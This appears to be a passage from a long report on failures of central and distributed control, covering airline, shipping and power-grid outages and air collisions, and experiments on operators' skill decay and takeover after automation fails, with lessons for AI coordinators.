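In January 2018, Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. He said volume had fallen by only 20% because people handled the rest manually. This is an executive's round figure, but it is plausible that a shipping company could handle most of its volume this way, since staff can take bookings by phone and most containers can wait a day. The average doesn't show what happened to refrigerated food or urgently needed parts. Maersk estimated its losses at $250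 million to $300 million.

The failure of July 19, 2024, was an accident caused by a faulty update that CrowdStrike, a security company, sent to its software on Windows computers. According to the company's analysis, the update used 21 inputs, but the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing input, Windows crashed. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million computers. They belonged to organizations that otherwise had little to do with one another, including airlines, hospitals and the delivery companies UPS and FedEx.

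CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers that had received it crashed again at every restart, and technicians had to repair them one by one. The UK program had failed in much the same way when it restarted with the same flight plan still waiting. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were online again after ten days. Fallback capacity differed between organizations, and nobody measured it for logistics as a whole.

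Delta Air Lines needed five days to recover and canceled about 7,000 flights, partly because its crew-scheduling software couldn't catch up with the changes after it restarted. Southwest Airlines had a similar problem in December 2022 without a faulty update. FlightGlobal reports that Southwest's software lost track of crews and aircraft after a severe storm, and that the airline canceled more than 16,700 flights in eleven days. A central scheduler relies on a record of where everything is, so restarting the computer doesn't restore service if that record is too inaccurate.

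### Measuring fallback capacity

| Failure | Shared component | Fallback capacity | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK flight plans, 2023 | The same software in the main system and backup | About 7.5% of normal plan processing | 6 hours for the system, about a week for passengers |
| US NOTAMs, 2023 | A database and its synchronized backups | No departures during the halt | About 2 hours for departures, after a night of repairs |
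| US air traffic network, 2026 | The network connecting facilities | Only exempt departures during the halt | Over 4 hours for departures, about 2 days for schedules |
| Maersk, 2017 | A global computer network | About 80% of cargo volume | 10 days |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Security software on 8.5 million computers | Different at each organization | 78 minutes to withdraw the update, 5 days at Delta |

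The percentages in the table aren't directly comparable, since one is a share of flight plans and another is a share of cargo. Even in the UK case, fallback capacity could be reported as 7.5% of normal plan processing, about 6% of expected traffic under the tightest limit, or 74% of the day's flights, so an operator could easily choose the figure that looks best.

It would be more informative to report both how long the network can run normally without the main system and what share of normal traffic it can handle after that. For the UK, these figures were about two and a half hours and about 6%, excluding exempt and long-distance flights. According to NATS, storing more than four hours of flight plans would hardly have raised either figure, because old plans become too inaccurate to use.

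A fallback can also have its own single point of failure. Staff typed flight plans at the seven UK terminals, but all the plans came out of one printer, in a format that they had to translate by hand. Two more terminals were in Scotland, but the staff there weren't trained to enter full plans. A rehearsal with real traffic volumes would probably have revealed both problems.

### What these investigations leave out

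Large central failures disrupt thousands of trips on the same day, and governments demand explanations. But if a central system prevents a collision by keeping a sector from getting too busy, there is nothing to investigate. Small local mistakes that each delay a few flights rarely lead to a public report. A collection of famous outages therefore makes central systems look worse than they are.

According to Civil Aviation Authority figures, equipment failures have caused just over 5% of NATS's en-route delay since 2011, while staff shortages and limited capacity have caused most of it. The 5% is an underestimate, because delay figures leave out canceled flights. Still, the program was very reliable, with one such failure in about 1,800 days. Nobody knows how often hundreds of people typing the same plans by hand would have made a serious mistake.

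Backups also stop some failures from becoming long outages. On July 30, 2025, a radar problem at the same UK control center disrupted flights, but NATS switched to a backup and fixed the problem in about 20 minutes.

How serious a report judges a problem to be can also depend on who writes it. NATS classified its inability to keep an up-to-date map of how all its systems connect as a "minor" finding, but the outside panel called it major. None of these cases comes from a power grid. The 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal involved poorly coordinated voltage control rather than the loss of one central computer.

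These investigations are good evidence of how central systems fail and what slows recovery, but they can't establish whether central systems fail more often, or do more harm overall, than distributed judgment would.

### Which lessons apply to AI

None of the failed systems used machine learning. The UK program followed rules that people had written and would have handled the same flight plan the same way every time. Some of the lessons still apply to AI, but others need to be adapted.

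The lesson about identical backups applies almost unchanged to AI models, since even separately developed models share many errors. A simpler program that works by a different method would be a better backup than a second copy of the model, even if it could handle only part of the traffic.

Copying changes to every backup at once is also dangerous. In all five cases in the table, the trouble began with a change to shared software, data or equipment. In the UK case, the change was the 2021 rewrite, which removed the protective check. An operator that regularly retrains an AI coordinator could keep the previous version as its backup until the new one has worked well for some time.

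**Unexpected but valid inputs.** A learning system might have handled the UK flight plan better, because it could have learned from past routes that a flight leaving UK airspace for Paris is far more likely to pass Deauville than North Dakota. But when learning systems are wrong, they often give a plausible answer instead of an error message, and a plausible but wrong route could have endangered aircraft.

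The good safety record in these cases therefore doesn't show that an AI coordinator would be safe. A separate checking program could reject a route that leaves an area before entering it, but not a bad plan that breaks no rule. Finding the cause of a failure could also take longer. The manufacturer delivered a permanent fix for the UK software within about three weeks, but a trained model may have no single faulty line for engineers to correct.

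**Limited manual fallback.** AI could reduce the share of work that people can take over when a central system fails, even if they keep all their skills. Suppose staff can manually process 60 flight plans an hour and normal traffic is 800. If a better central system allows traffic to grow to 1,200, the share they can process drops from 7.5% to 5%. Planning traffic for a whole country is also much harder than typing in flight plans, so people might be able to take over an even smaller share of an AI coordinator's work.

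Any networked system is a target for attackers, whether or not it uses AI. Maersk's offices were spread around the world, but their shared network left them exposed. An attacker who controlled an AI coordinator could shut it down or, for example, use it to send out harmful plans that look normal. Operators would then need a way to disconnect it and a fallback that the attacker couldn't reach. Maersk still had a copy of its data only because a power failure in Ghana had taken that copy offline, but a network operator could keep one offline on purpose.

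## Investigations of accidents from poorly coordinated local decisions

At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, a blackout cut power to more than 50 million people across all of mainland Spain and Portugal. Control-room staff, power-plant companies and automatic switches on solar panels had each responded to local conditions under poorly coordinated rules, and the grid collapsed in less than 90 seconds.

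ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, convened 49 experts to find the technical causes, and they published their final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* lists staff of Spain's grid operator, Red Eléctrica, and of the Spanish regulator among the members, though experts from Austria and Hungary led the work.

### Why the voltage was hard to control

Voltage rises when a grid has more reactive power than nearby equipment absorbs. Bialek (2026) explains in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* that a heavily loaded power line absorbs reactive power, while a lightly loaded one supplies it. Voltage therefore tends to rise when lines carry less power, as often happens on sunny days when rooftop panels meet much of the local demand.

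Large nuclear, gas, coal and hydroelectric generators can absorb more or less reactive power as the voltage changes. Spain's wind and solar plants could have done this too, but the rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their power output. If a solar plant halved its output, it also absorbed half as much reactive power, just as the power lines, now carrying less power, began to supply more reactive power.

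Red Eléctrica also had shunt reactors, large coils that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. They are either on or off, and the company's staff switched them by hand.

Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt (kV) lines below 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV. According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Spanish generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The grid could therefore be within its voltage limit but at most 5 kV below the level above which power plants were allowed to disconnect.

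### From the first oscillation to the blackout

The grid was already hard to manage that morning. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which the Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for, counts more than a hundred manual switching actions that affected voltage. Operators switched one reactor in the south six times in three hours. Some solar and wind plants also cut their output abruptly when electricity prices turned negative. Only ten conventional plants were controlling voltage, the fewest on any day that year, because one had dropped out the night before. Few of them were in the southwest, where most of the wind and solar power was.

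Just after noon, the grid began to oscillate, meaning that generators in one region sped up and slowed down slightly relative to those in another, and power surged back and forth between them. The first episode lasted from 12:03 to 12:08 and mostly affected Spain and Portugal. Investigators traced it to the controls of a single power plant. In the second, from 12:19 to 12:22, Iberian generators oscillated against those in eastern Europe, a pattern operators knew well.

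Following an agreed procedure, Spanish and French operators reconnected lines, reduced exports to France and set the direct-current link between the countries to a fixed flow. They also disconnected some reactors because the voltage had dropped during the oscillations. These steps stopped the oscillations, but they left the lines carrying less power and supplying reactive power, with fewer reactors to absorb it.

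At 12:32, before the voltage began to climb, it was still below 420 kV and the oscillations were over. According to ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), about 58% of reactor capacity was in use at that moment.

| Time | Event | Size |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00–12:32:48 | Large wind and solar plants reduce their output | About 500 MW |
| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Smaller wind and solar plants disconnect or reduce output | 208 MW |
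| 12:32:00–12:32:57 | Net demand rises, partly because rooftop panels disconnect | About 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects several plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
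| 12:33:21 | Relays disconnect the alternating-current lines to France | |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects and the blackout is complete | |

Excluding the first row, the losses by 12:33:18 total about 2,500 MW. Each plant that disconnected took power off the lines and stopped absorbing reactive power. Both raised the voltage, which made the next plant disconnect.

When the Granada transformer disconnected, the voltage on its 400-kV side was 417.9 kV, well within the limit, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. The voltage was too high on the other side, in the smaller network that linked the transformer to the plants. The panel could not explain most of the disconnections at 12:33:17. According to pv magazine, several plant owners said they had no fault records.

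When frequency fell, relays in both countries cut off customers as designed. This last line of defense raised the voltage further, because those customers had been absorbing reactive power and loading the lines. Bialek adds that the grid would have collapsed even if the relays had not acted.

Portugal restored its whole grid at 12:22 a.m., about 12 hours after the blackout began, and Spain did so at about 4 a.m., after nearly 16 hours. Engineers tried to restart parts of Spain from local power plants, but this failed in six areas, which had to wait for power from their neighbors. Telephone links to power plants and local grid companies also failed. The panel's work concerns the loss of service, but the blackout also harmed people. In Galicia, fumes from a home generator killed three members of one family.

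### What automation could have fixed

The reactors are the clearest case for automation. The voltage climbed for almost a minute before the Granada transformer disconnected, which is long enough for an automatic switch to connect a reactor, but hardly long enough for an operator to notice the rise, choose a reactor and connect it. Bialek notes that about half the reactors in France can connect automatically when voltage rises fast.

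But a relay beside the reactor can measure the voltage and operate the switch without outside instructions, much as a governor responds to frequency. Bialek argues that voltage control has to be local because reactive power can't travel far. The slow reactors are therefore much stronger evidence for automating control than for centralizing it.

A central system could have helped more by showing operators what was happening. According to pv magazine, they had no live view of the gap between the reactive power they had requested from generators and what they were getting. Better software might also have warned them that their measures against the oscillations would raise the voltage. EPRI says control-room simulations typically run every 5 to 15 minutes. In one ten-minute period that day, operators disconnected 17 reactors and reconnected five lines, so a simulation could have been out of date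 before they read it.

A faster AI system could narrow that gap, but only if its data were right. Grid operators could not monitor most rooftop panels, and a model built on the assumption that power plants would stay connected up to the legal limit would have been wrong about several of them. EPRI points out that no public report describes which tools the Spanish control room had or what they showed.

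The other weaknesses came from rules and equipment settings:

| Weakness | What could have fixed it |
|---|---|
| Staff switched reactors by hand | Automatic switches, local or central |
| Operators couldn't see how much reactive power generators absorbed | Central monitoring |
| Measures against oscillations raised the voltage | Faster central simulation or a better procedure |
| Wind and solar plants did not respond to voltage | New rules |
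| Conventional plants paid no penalty for missing their targets | New rules |
| The operating limit was close to the disconnection limit | New rules |
| Some plants disconnected below the required voltage | Correct settings, with regular checks |
| Rooftop panels disconnected when voltage rose | New equipment standards |

An AI coordinator could have asked a solar plant to absorb more reactive power, but under the Spanish rules the plant wasn't set up to respond. Portugal had similar conditions that day. Its wind and solar plants above 1 MW help control voltage, and no Portuguese plant disconnected until the surge arrived from Spain. Portugal also had a lower voltage limit, so comparing the two countries can't show how much each rule contributed.

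### Red Eléctrica's account

Red Eléctrica denies that it caused the blackout. In *The SO presents its report* (2025), it blames plants that disconnected while the voltage was within limits and conventional generators that absorbed too little reactive power. It says the reactors worked correctly but could not replace the continuous control that those generators were required to provide. The panel's finding that manual switching was too slow is consistent with this, because even a working reactor absorbs no reactive power while it is disconnected.

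Red Eléctrica's best argument rests on simulations by panel members from outside the company, which it cited after the panel reported (Red Eléctrica, 2026). In these simulations, the blackout did not happen if the conventional generators absorbed more reactive power. Balkan Green Energy News reports that the Spanish government's inquiry also found that some plants had supplied reactive power when Red Eléctrica asked them to absorb it.

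Its other main argument is weaker. Operators plan a grid to survive the loss of any one component, and Red Eléctrica says at least nine generation disconnections were incorrect. But high voltage was a shared cause of these disconnections, and each one made the next more likely. Planning for one failure at a time doesn't protect against a common-cause failure.

Red Eléctrica had also planned the day assuming that every plant would meet its obligations. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the panel found that generators had fallen short before. Six days earlier, voltage in the southwest had risen above 435 kV, and protection equipment had disconnected some of the grid's users.

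EPRI asks why nobody restarted hydroelectric plants, many of which can start quickly, stabilize voltage and damp oscillations. The question is reasonable, although EPRI's sponsors own power plants and have an interest in the answer.

The regulator's role is in dispute too. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) says Red Eléctrica had already identified the problem with the rules for wind and solar plants and was waiting for approval to change them. Spain's regulator, CNMC (2026), maintains that the rules and mechanisms needed to secure the supply were in place on the day of the blackout. In April 2026, it opened disciplinary cases against Red Eléctrica and several power companies. These cases can take up to 18 months and, according to CNMC (2026), do not in themselves assign blame for the blackout. Red Eléctrica (2026) wants its case dropped and alleges a conflict of interest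 at the regulator.

Red Eléctrica set voltage targets that it could not enforce, the generators could miss them without penalty, and the regulator was slow to change the rules. Each could see part of the problem and had some reason to think that another would deal with it. A central coordinator with the authority to enforce its instructions would not have that reason to leave the problem to others.

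### The 2003 blackout in North America

On August 14, 2003, about 50 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. The operators had far longer to act than those in Spain, but they didn't know they needed to.

A joint US-Canadian task force found that the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. without warning the operators. The main server failed at 2:41. The backup took over the same stalled program and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the server but did not check with the operators that the alarms were working again. The operators' screens still received data, but the operators relied on alarms to notice changes.

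Between 3:05 and 3:41, three of FirstEnergy's major lines sagged into trees and disconnected, although none was carrying more than its rated load. Neighboring utilities called to ask about the trouble, but FirstEnergy's operators saw no alarms and did not believe their own grid was failing.

MISO, the regional coordinator responsible for FirstEnergy, should have caught the problem. Its software for estimating the state of the grid had been giving bad results since about 12:15. An analyst had switched off its automatic runs to correct an error and then forgotten to switch them back on. The software was fully working again at 4:04, two minutes before the cascade began. A different coordinator, PJM, was responsible for the neighboring utility, and MISO and PJM had no joint procedure for a problem on their shared border.

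The task force concluded that cutting off about 1,500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron could have stopped the cascade. Instead, the grid lost about 61,800 MW. Some areas of the United States had no power for up to four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The epidemiologists Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell later estimated that about 90 more people than usual died in New York City.

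The case is evidence against both distributed and central control. Separate utilities and coordinators had no shared view of the grid, and central monitoring could have provided one. But FirstEnergy's operators lost their own view because they depended on one alarm program, whose backup failed in the same way, and MISO lacked its wider view for a similar reason. A central AI adviser could likewise leave operators worse informed if it failed unnoticed. A simple signal showing whether the alarm program was still running would have helped FirstEnergy's operators.

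Afterwards, a 2005 law made previously voluntary reliability standards enforceable, with fines of up to $1 million a day. The standards cover tree trimming, operator training and the tools that coordinators must have. Utilities also installed many more sensors with synchronized clocks, so operators in different regions can compare measurements from the same moment.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

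On the night of July 1, 2002, a Russian airliner and a cargo jet were on converging courses at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was responsible for both. He was working alone at two screens while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone line and part of his conflict-warning system. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and repeatedly tried to telephone him, but could not get through.

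Forty-three seconds before the collision, the controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, their collision-avoidance unit issued an instruction to climb, and the unit on the cargo jet issued one to descend. The cargo crew followed their unit's instruction. A Russian pilot pointed out that their unit was announcing "climb", but the controller repeated his instruction and the Russian crew kept descending. The cargo crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision, but the controller missed the message. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

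The aircraft collided at about 34,900 feet after both descended, the cargo jet on instructions from its collision-avoidance unit and the Russian airliner on instructions from the controller. If the cargo jet had carried no unit and stayed level, the airliner would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If both crews had followed their units, one would have climbed and the other descended. Either the controller or the units alone would probably have prevented the collision.

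The two units had coordinated with each other, but neither could send its advice to the controller. German investigators found that the international rules, the manufacturer's instructions and the airline's manual conflicted on what a pilot should do. The Russian airline's manual gave priority to the controller's instructions and described the unit as an additional aid. The cargo crew had learned to follow the unit.

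Seventeen months before the Überlingen collision, two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided when one crew followed a controller and the other followed its collision-avoidance unit. The sudden maneuvers injured about 100 people. ICAO did not make clear until 2003, after Überlingen, that crews should follow the unit over the controller. Engineers later improved the software's ability to reverse its advice when the other aircraft moves the wrong way.

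At Überlingen, each crew was following guidance it had been given. The same hazard could arise if a network gives an AI coordinator authority alongside its local operators. If an operator disconnects a line while the coordinator is rerouting power onto it, the two actions together could do more harm than either would alone. Both need a rule, set beforehand, for whose decision stands, and that rule can depend on how much time is left. Everyone else who might act on the rule, including the equipment makers, also needs to know it.

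### When operators prevented harm

Local decisions have also kept networks safe when equipment failed. On September 25, 2007, a telecommunications failure cut most of the radio and telephone links at the air traffic control center in Memphis, Tennessee. Controllers used their own cell phones to call neighboring centers, which took over flights and kept other traffic out. The airspace was closed to most traffic for about three hours, but no aircraft collided, because controllers had found another way to share information and aircraft could fly elsewhere.

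In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity companies and cut off about 225,000 customers. They also damaged the equipment operators used to control substations remotely. Staff drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, and everyone had power again within about six hours. This worked because the companies still had manual switches and staff who knew how to use them.

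A central order and local judgment can also work together. On September 11, 2001, after hijackers had crashed airliners into the World Trade Center and the Pentagon, the FAA's Command Center ordered every aircraft over the United States to land at the nearest airport. Thousands of controllers could not have agreed on this by themselves. There was no plan for carrying out the order, so controllers and pilots worked out between them which aircraft could land where, which no single office could have done so quickly by hand. The 9/11 Commission recorded that about 4,500 aircraft landed without incident.

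In all three cases, people had minutes or hours to act. The Spanish operators also did well when they had minutes, stopping two oscillations. They had no chance to intervene in the final seconds, when local relays kept the collapse from spreading by disconnecting Spain from France. That disconnection was also a local decision, but people had made it years earlier when they chose the relay settings.

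Investigators can often establish how an accident happened by working out what one change would have done, and this kind of evidence is strong even from a single case. The Iberian panel's simulations show that absorbing more reactive power would have stopped the collapse, but that adding spinning generators to steady the frequency would not have. The 1,500 MW estimate for Ohio and the altitudes over Überlingen are also evidence of this kind.

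An accident investigation doesn't measure how often such accidents happen. The panel called the Iberian blackout the first of its kind in Europe and the most severe in over 20 years. For one event in 20 years, the 95% confidence interval for the average rate runs from one every 4 years to one every 800. Cases where operators prevented an accident are even harder to count, because many go unrecorded.

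## Experiments on operators' skills and their ability to take over

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to people. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argued that this leaves operators with the hardest cases and removes the everyday practice that would prepare them.

"Ironies of Automation", Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper, is mainly about industrial plants. To move a process to a new level, an experienced operator makes a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots the target in both directions. An experienced operator who has only watched the controls for years may have become a beginner again. But operators usually have to take over because something has gone wrong, and they then need more skill than usual.

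Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by controlling it and seeing the results. In 1983, many automated plants still had operators who had once run them by hand. Bainbridge mentioned a concern that these plants relied on skills from that earlier work, which later generations of operators would not have.

Operators also need an up-to-date picture of the process. Those who controlled a plant by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

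Supervising a computer is also hard. Even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for a rare event for longer than about half an hour. A person also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them if the computer has the job because it decides faster and better than a person. A good automatic controller can hide a growing fault by compensating for it until the fault becomes too large. The job is also boring. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night to keep the operators from switching the process to manual.

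### Three ways a takeover can go wrong

Suppose software has put an airport's arrivals in order for five years, and one afternoon it starts sending two aircraft towards the same gap. The controller on duty may handle this badly for at least three reasons:

- The controller has forgotten how to sequence aircraft by hand. This is *skill decay*, the loss of an ability through lack of practice.
- The controller still has the skill but hasn't been following the traffic, and needs time to work out which aircraft are where. Researchers call this a loss of *situation awareness*.
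- The controller could see the problem and fix it, but doesn't look, because the software has always been right. This is misplaced trust.

Advance notice helps distinguish lost skill from lost awareness or misplaced trust. If a controller learns at two o'clock that the software will be off from three, they have time to study the traffic and know they can't rely on the software, so any remaining trouble is probably lost skill. A controller who sequenced aircraft by hand yesterday has the skill, so a slow takeover today points to lost awareness or misplaced trust.

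The three can also reinforce each other. People who trust a system may stop following what it does, and after some years they may no longer be able to do the work themselves.

### What airline pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014), the best-known test of skill decay in a cockpit, studied only 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. They averaged 17,844 hours of flying experience, mostly in highly automated aircraft.

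On arrival at the airport, each pilot flew with the autopilot, by hand with a flight director, and by hand without one. A flight director calculates the control movements needed and displays them to the pilot. The pilots also flew approaches and missed approaches by hand. In a missed approach, the pilot breaks off the landing and climbs away. The table gives the share of assignments in which a pilot strayed by more than 10 knots or 300 feet, or went fully off the scale of the course display.

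| Phase and type of error | Autopilot | By hand, with flight director | By hand, without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival: course | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Arrival: speed | 8% | 23% | 15% |
| Arrival: altitude | 2% | 10% | 10% |
| Approach: sideways position | Not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: descent path | Not tested | 0% | 13% |
| Approach: speed | Not tested | 0% | 6% |
| Approach: altitude | Not tested | 0% | 0% |
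| Missed approach: course | Not tested | 6% | 13% |
| Missed approach: speed | Not tested | 6% | 38% |
| Missed approach: altitude | Not tested | 0% | 6% |

The only statistically significant difference was in speed during the missed approach. The paper is inconsistent about this result. Pilots did worse with the flight director according to the text, but worse without it according to the table.

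Casner and colleagues concluded that pilots' hand control and instrument scanning skills were rusty but largely intact. Only two of the 16 pilots ever practiced with both the autopilot and the flight director off, so these skills had lasted with very little use. But a test of so few pilots could easily have missed a moderate decline. On arrival, pilots made speed errors on 4 of 48 assignments with the autopilot and on 11 of 48 when flying by hand with the flight director.

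The pilots had much more trouble when they had to think through the flight themselves. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg of the route, so the pilots had to navigate by radio beacons. All of them had learned to do this, but none still practiced it.

All but one of the pilots could tune a beacon and fly to it, but only one made no errors when they later had to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four failed to start a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point for breaking off the landing by at least two nautical miles. Three went below the minimum altitude for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards.

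Casner and colleagues then introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Fault | Noticed something wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lags | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator is off | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
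| All airspeed indicators are wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% set off the stall warning |

The last fault was a common-cause failure, because one blockage made every airspeed indicator in the cockpit give false readings. Nearly all the pilots eventually worked out what was wrong, but 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, half of them at least four times. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, as they should, but only five added thrust.

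In the 20-region example, a center's overseers had to catch between 75% and 94% of its errors before they took effect. The pilots' diagnosis rates mostly fall in or near that range, but far fewer pilots prevented the consequences. Only 25% stayed at their assigned altitude when the altimeter failed. The comparison is rough because an instrument fault differs from a bad traffic plan. Still, an operator who measures only whether supervisors eventually find a fault will overestimate how much protection they provide.

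The experiment has two important limits. Nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation, and there was no comparison group that still navigated by beacon every day. The researchers therefore inferred a decline from poor performance at tasks that the pilots no longer practiced. The inference is plausible because, in an older experiment they describe, pilots tested before and after four months without flying retained their hand-eye skills well but remembered procedures significantly worse.

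Second, each pilot was paired with a colleague who carried out orders but had agreed not to point out mistakes. A real copilot would probably have caught some of these errors.

The researchers also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20% of the answers had nothing to do with the flight, compared with about 7% when pilots flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that these pilots may have stopped following the flight when the computer was flying, and so lost the habit of tracking it themselves. If so, watching attentively helps to preserve a skill. But with so few pilots, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Some pilots may also find it harder to concentrate, with or without automation.

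### How fast a new skill fades

In *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020) measured how much skill 38 beginners lost over six months, because airline pilots can't stop flying for that long for a study. The participants used a sidestick to try to keep a simulated airliner at a target angle that kept changing. Each completed 100 practice runs of 90 seconds. One group came back after six months, another after three and six months, and a third after two, four and six months.

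All three groups did significantly worse at their first retest than at the end of training. The group retested after six months was not significantly worse than the group retested after two, so most of the loss seems to have come early. The researchers had expected little loss at first and more later. Each group had only about 13 people, so the pattern of loss over time is still uncertain.

Participants regained lost skill faster than they had first learned it. Five refresher runs restored the skill of the group that returned after two months, but not of the group that returned after three. Participants retained control of the aircraft's pitch better than its roll, which they had learned more slowly.

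The amount of practice probably explains why this result seems to contradict Casner's finding that manual control skills last. The beginners had two and a half hours of practice, while the pilots had thousands. An experienced operator can probably go without practice for much longer than someone who has only just reached an acceptable standard.

Casner and colleagues say their results may no longer hold if airlines reduce basic training in hand flying. Similarly, a controller who joins after an AI coordinator arrives might never build the skill that today's controllers could neglect for a while without much harm.

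### When automation fails without warning

In a takeover experiment, people supervise a system that works for a while and then makes a mistake. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports one with 204 students at the University of Western Australia. The students controlled a simulated sector, typically with eight aircraft in it, and had to keep aircraft from coming too close to each other.

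Half the students had software that highlighted every pair of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. They had to decide which pairs were real threats and then act. The other half had software that resolved the threats by itself. Both versions dealt with 24 of 30 threats and missed the other six.

Students whose software normally acted for them resolved about as many of the threats it missed as the other group did, but took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve them. Lost skill can't explain the delay, because all the students had practiced the task by hand for half an hour shortly before. The cause must be lost awareness, misplaced trust or both, but the experiment didn't measure awareness.

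Whether a 12-second delay matters depends on the decision. A grid engineer with four minutes to decide could spare the time, but the delay could be fatal for a pilot responding to a collision-avoidance alert.

In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) used the same two kinds of software with 192 participants, but made the automation fail only once. They compared four arrangements, and the table shows the results relative to participants who had only the software that acts by itself.

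| What participants had | What failed | Share who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Software that acts | The software that acts | Baseline |
| Both kinds | Only the software that acts | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both kinds | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

When the highlighting still worked, it helped people catch the other program's mistake, and they did so 23.6 seconds faster than the baseline group. When the highlighting failed, people did much worse. Bowden and colleagues think participants relied on the highlights to decide where to look, and so overlooked pairs that were not highlighted.

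People misplaced their trust in the highlighting software even though it left every decision to them. People can keep full authority over a decision and still lose control of it if a program chooses what they look at. Something similar happened at FirstEnergy in 2003, when operators relied on alarms that had stopped working.

Highlighting worked much better in the experiment with six failures than in the one with a single failure. The students may have learned from the early misses that the highlights were incomplete and started searching on their own. If so, the first failure is the most dangerous, and tests with repeated failures overstate how well supervisors would handle it.

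In *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced controllers with an aid that detected conflicts between aircraft. The controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when the aid was reliable. When it was inaccurate, they were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they had no aid.

In a 1995 experiment by Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions with help from a computer program. After the program failed, those who had left more of the decision to it took longer to decide and understood the situation less well. Endsley and Kiris thought this was mainly because these people had been receiving decisions passively instead of working them out.

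Skill matters in takeovers even in experiments too short for anyone to lose it. In *Operator selection for human-automation teaming* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2024), people who were better at judging conflicts by hand stepped in faster and more accurately when automation failed, though much of the difference between people remained unexplained. The experiment compared people rather than following them over time, but it gives a reason to expect that a controller whose skill has faded will take over more slowly.

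### Does trust itself cause the trouble?

People did not always do worse when they trusted a system more, which suggests that trust alone isn't the problem. In the 2025 experiment, Griffiths and colleagues asked the students to rate their trust, workload and fatigue from 1 to 10 every three minutes. When a student's trust was one point above that student's own average, the odds of resolving the next missed threat were 1.36 times higher. However, an earlier study by the same team found that students who already trusted the software a lot became slower when their trust rose further.

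One explanation for the newer result is that some students had learned when the software was likely to be right, so they had good reason to trust it more. Trust is harmful when it exceeds what the system's reliability justifies, and a single trust rating can't show whether it does. Surveying controllers about whether they trust a new tool will therefore tell a manager little about how they would handle its failure.

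Workload predicted poor takeovers more clearly. For each point that a student's workload rose above their own average, their odds of resolving a missed threat fell by a factor of 1.75. Fatigue had a similar but smaller effect. These students did worse when they were busier than usual, although researchers often blame poor takeovers on boredom. In a real network, heavy traffic could leave controllers with the least attention to spare when a failure would do the most harm.

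### Does more automation make takeovers worse?

A single experiment can't show how much automation is too much. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for "degree of automation"), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, describes a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that several of the same researchers published in 2014. The more of a task a system took over, the better performance was while the system worked and the worse it was when the system failed. The researchers called this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

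Rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1, measured how consistently the experiments linked more automation to better or worse results. A value of +1 would mean that more automation always went with better performance. The average was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after a failure. It was −0.29 for situation awareness, so people tended to know less about what was happening when more was automated. The correlations don't show how large these effects were in seconds or errors.

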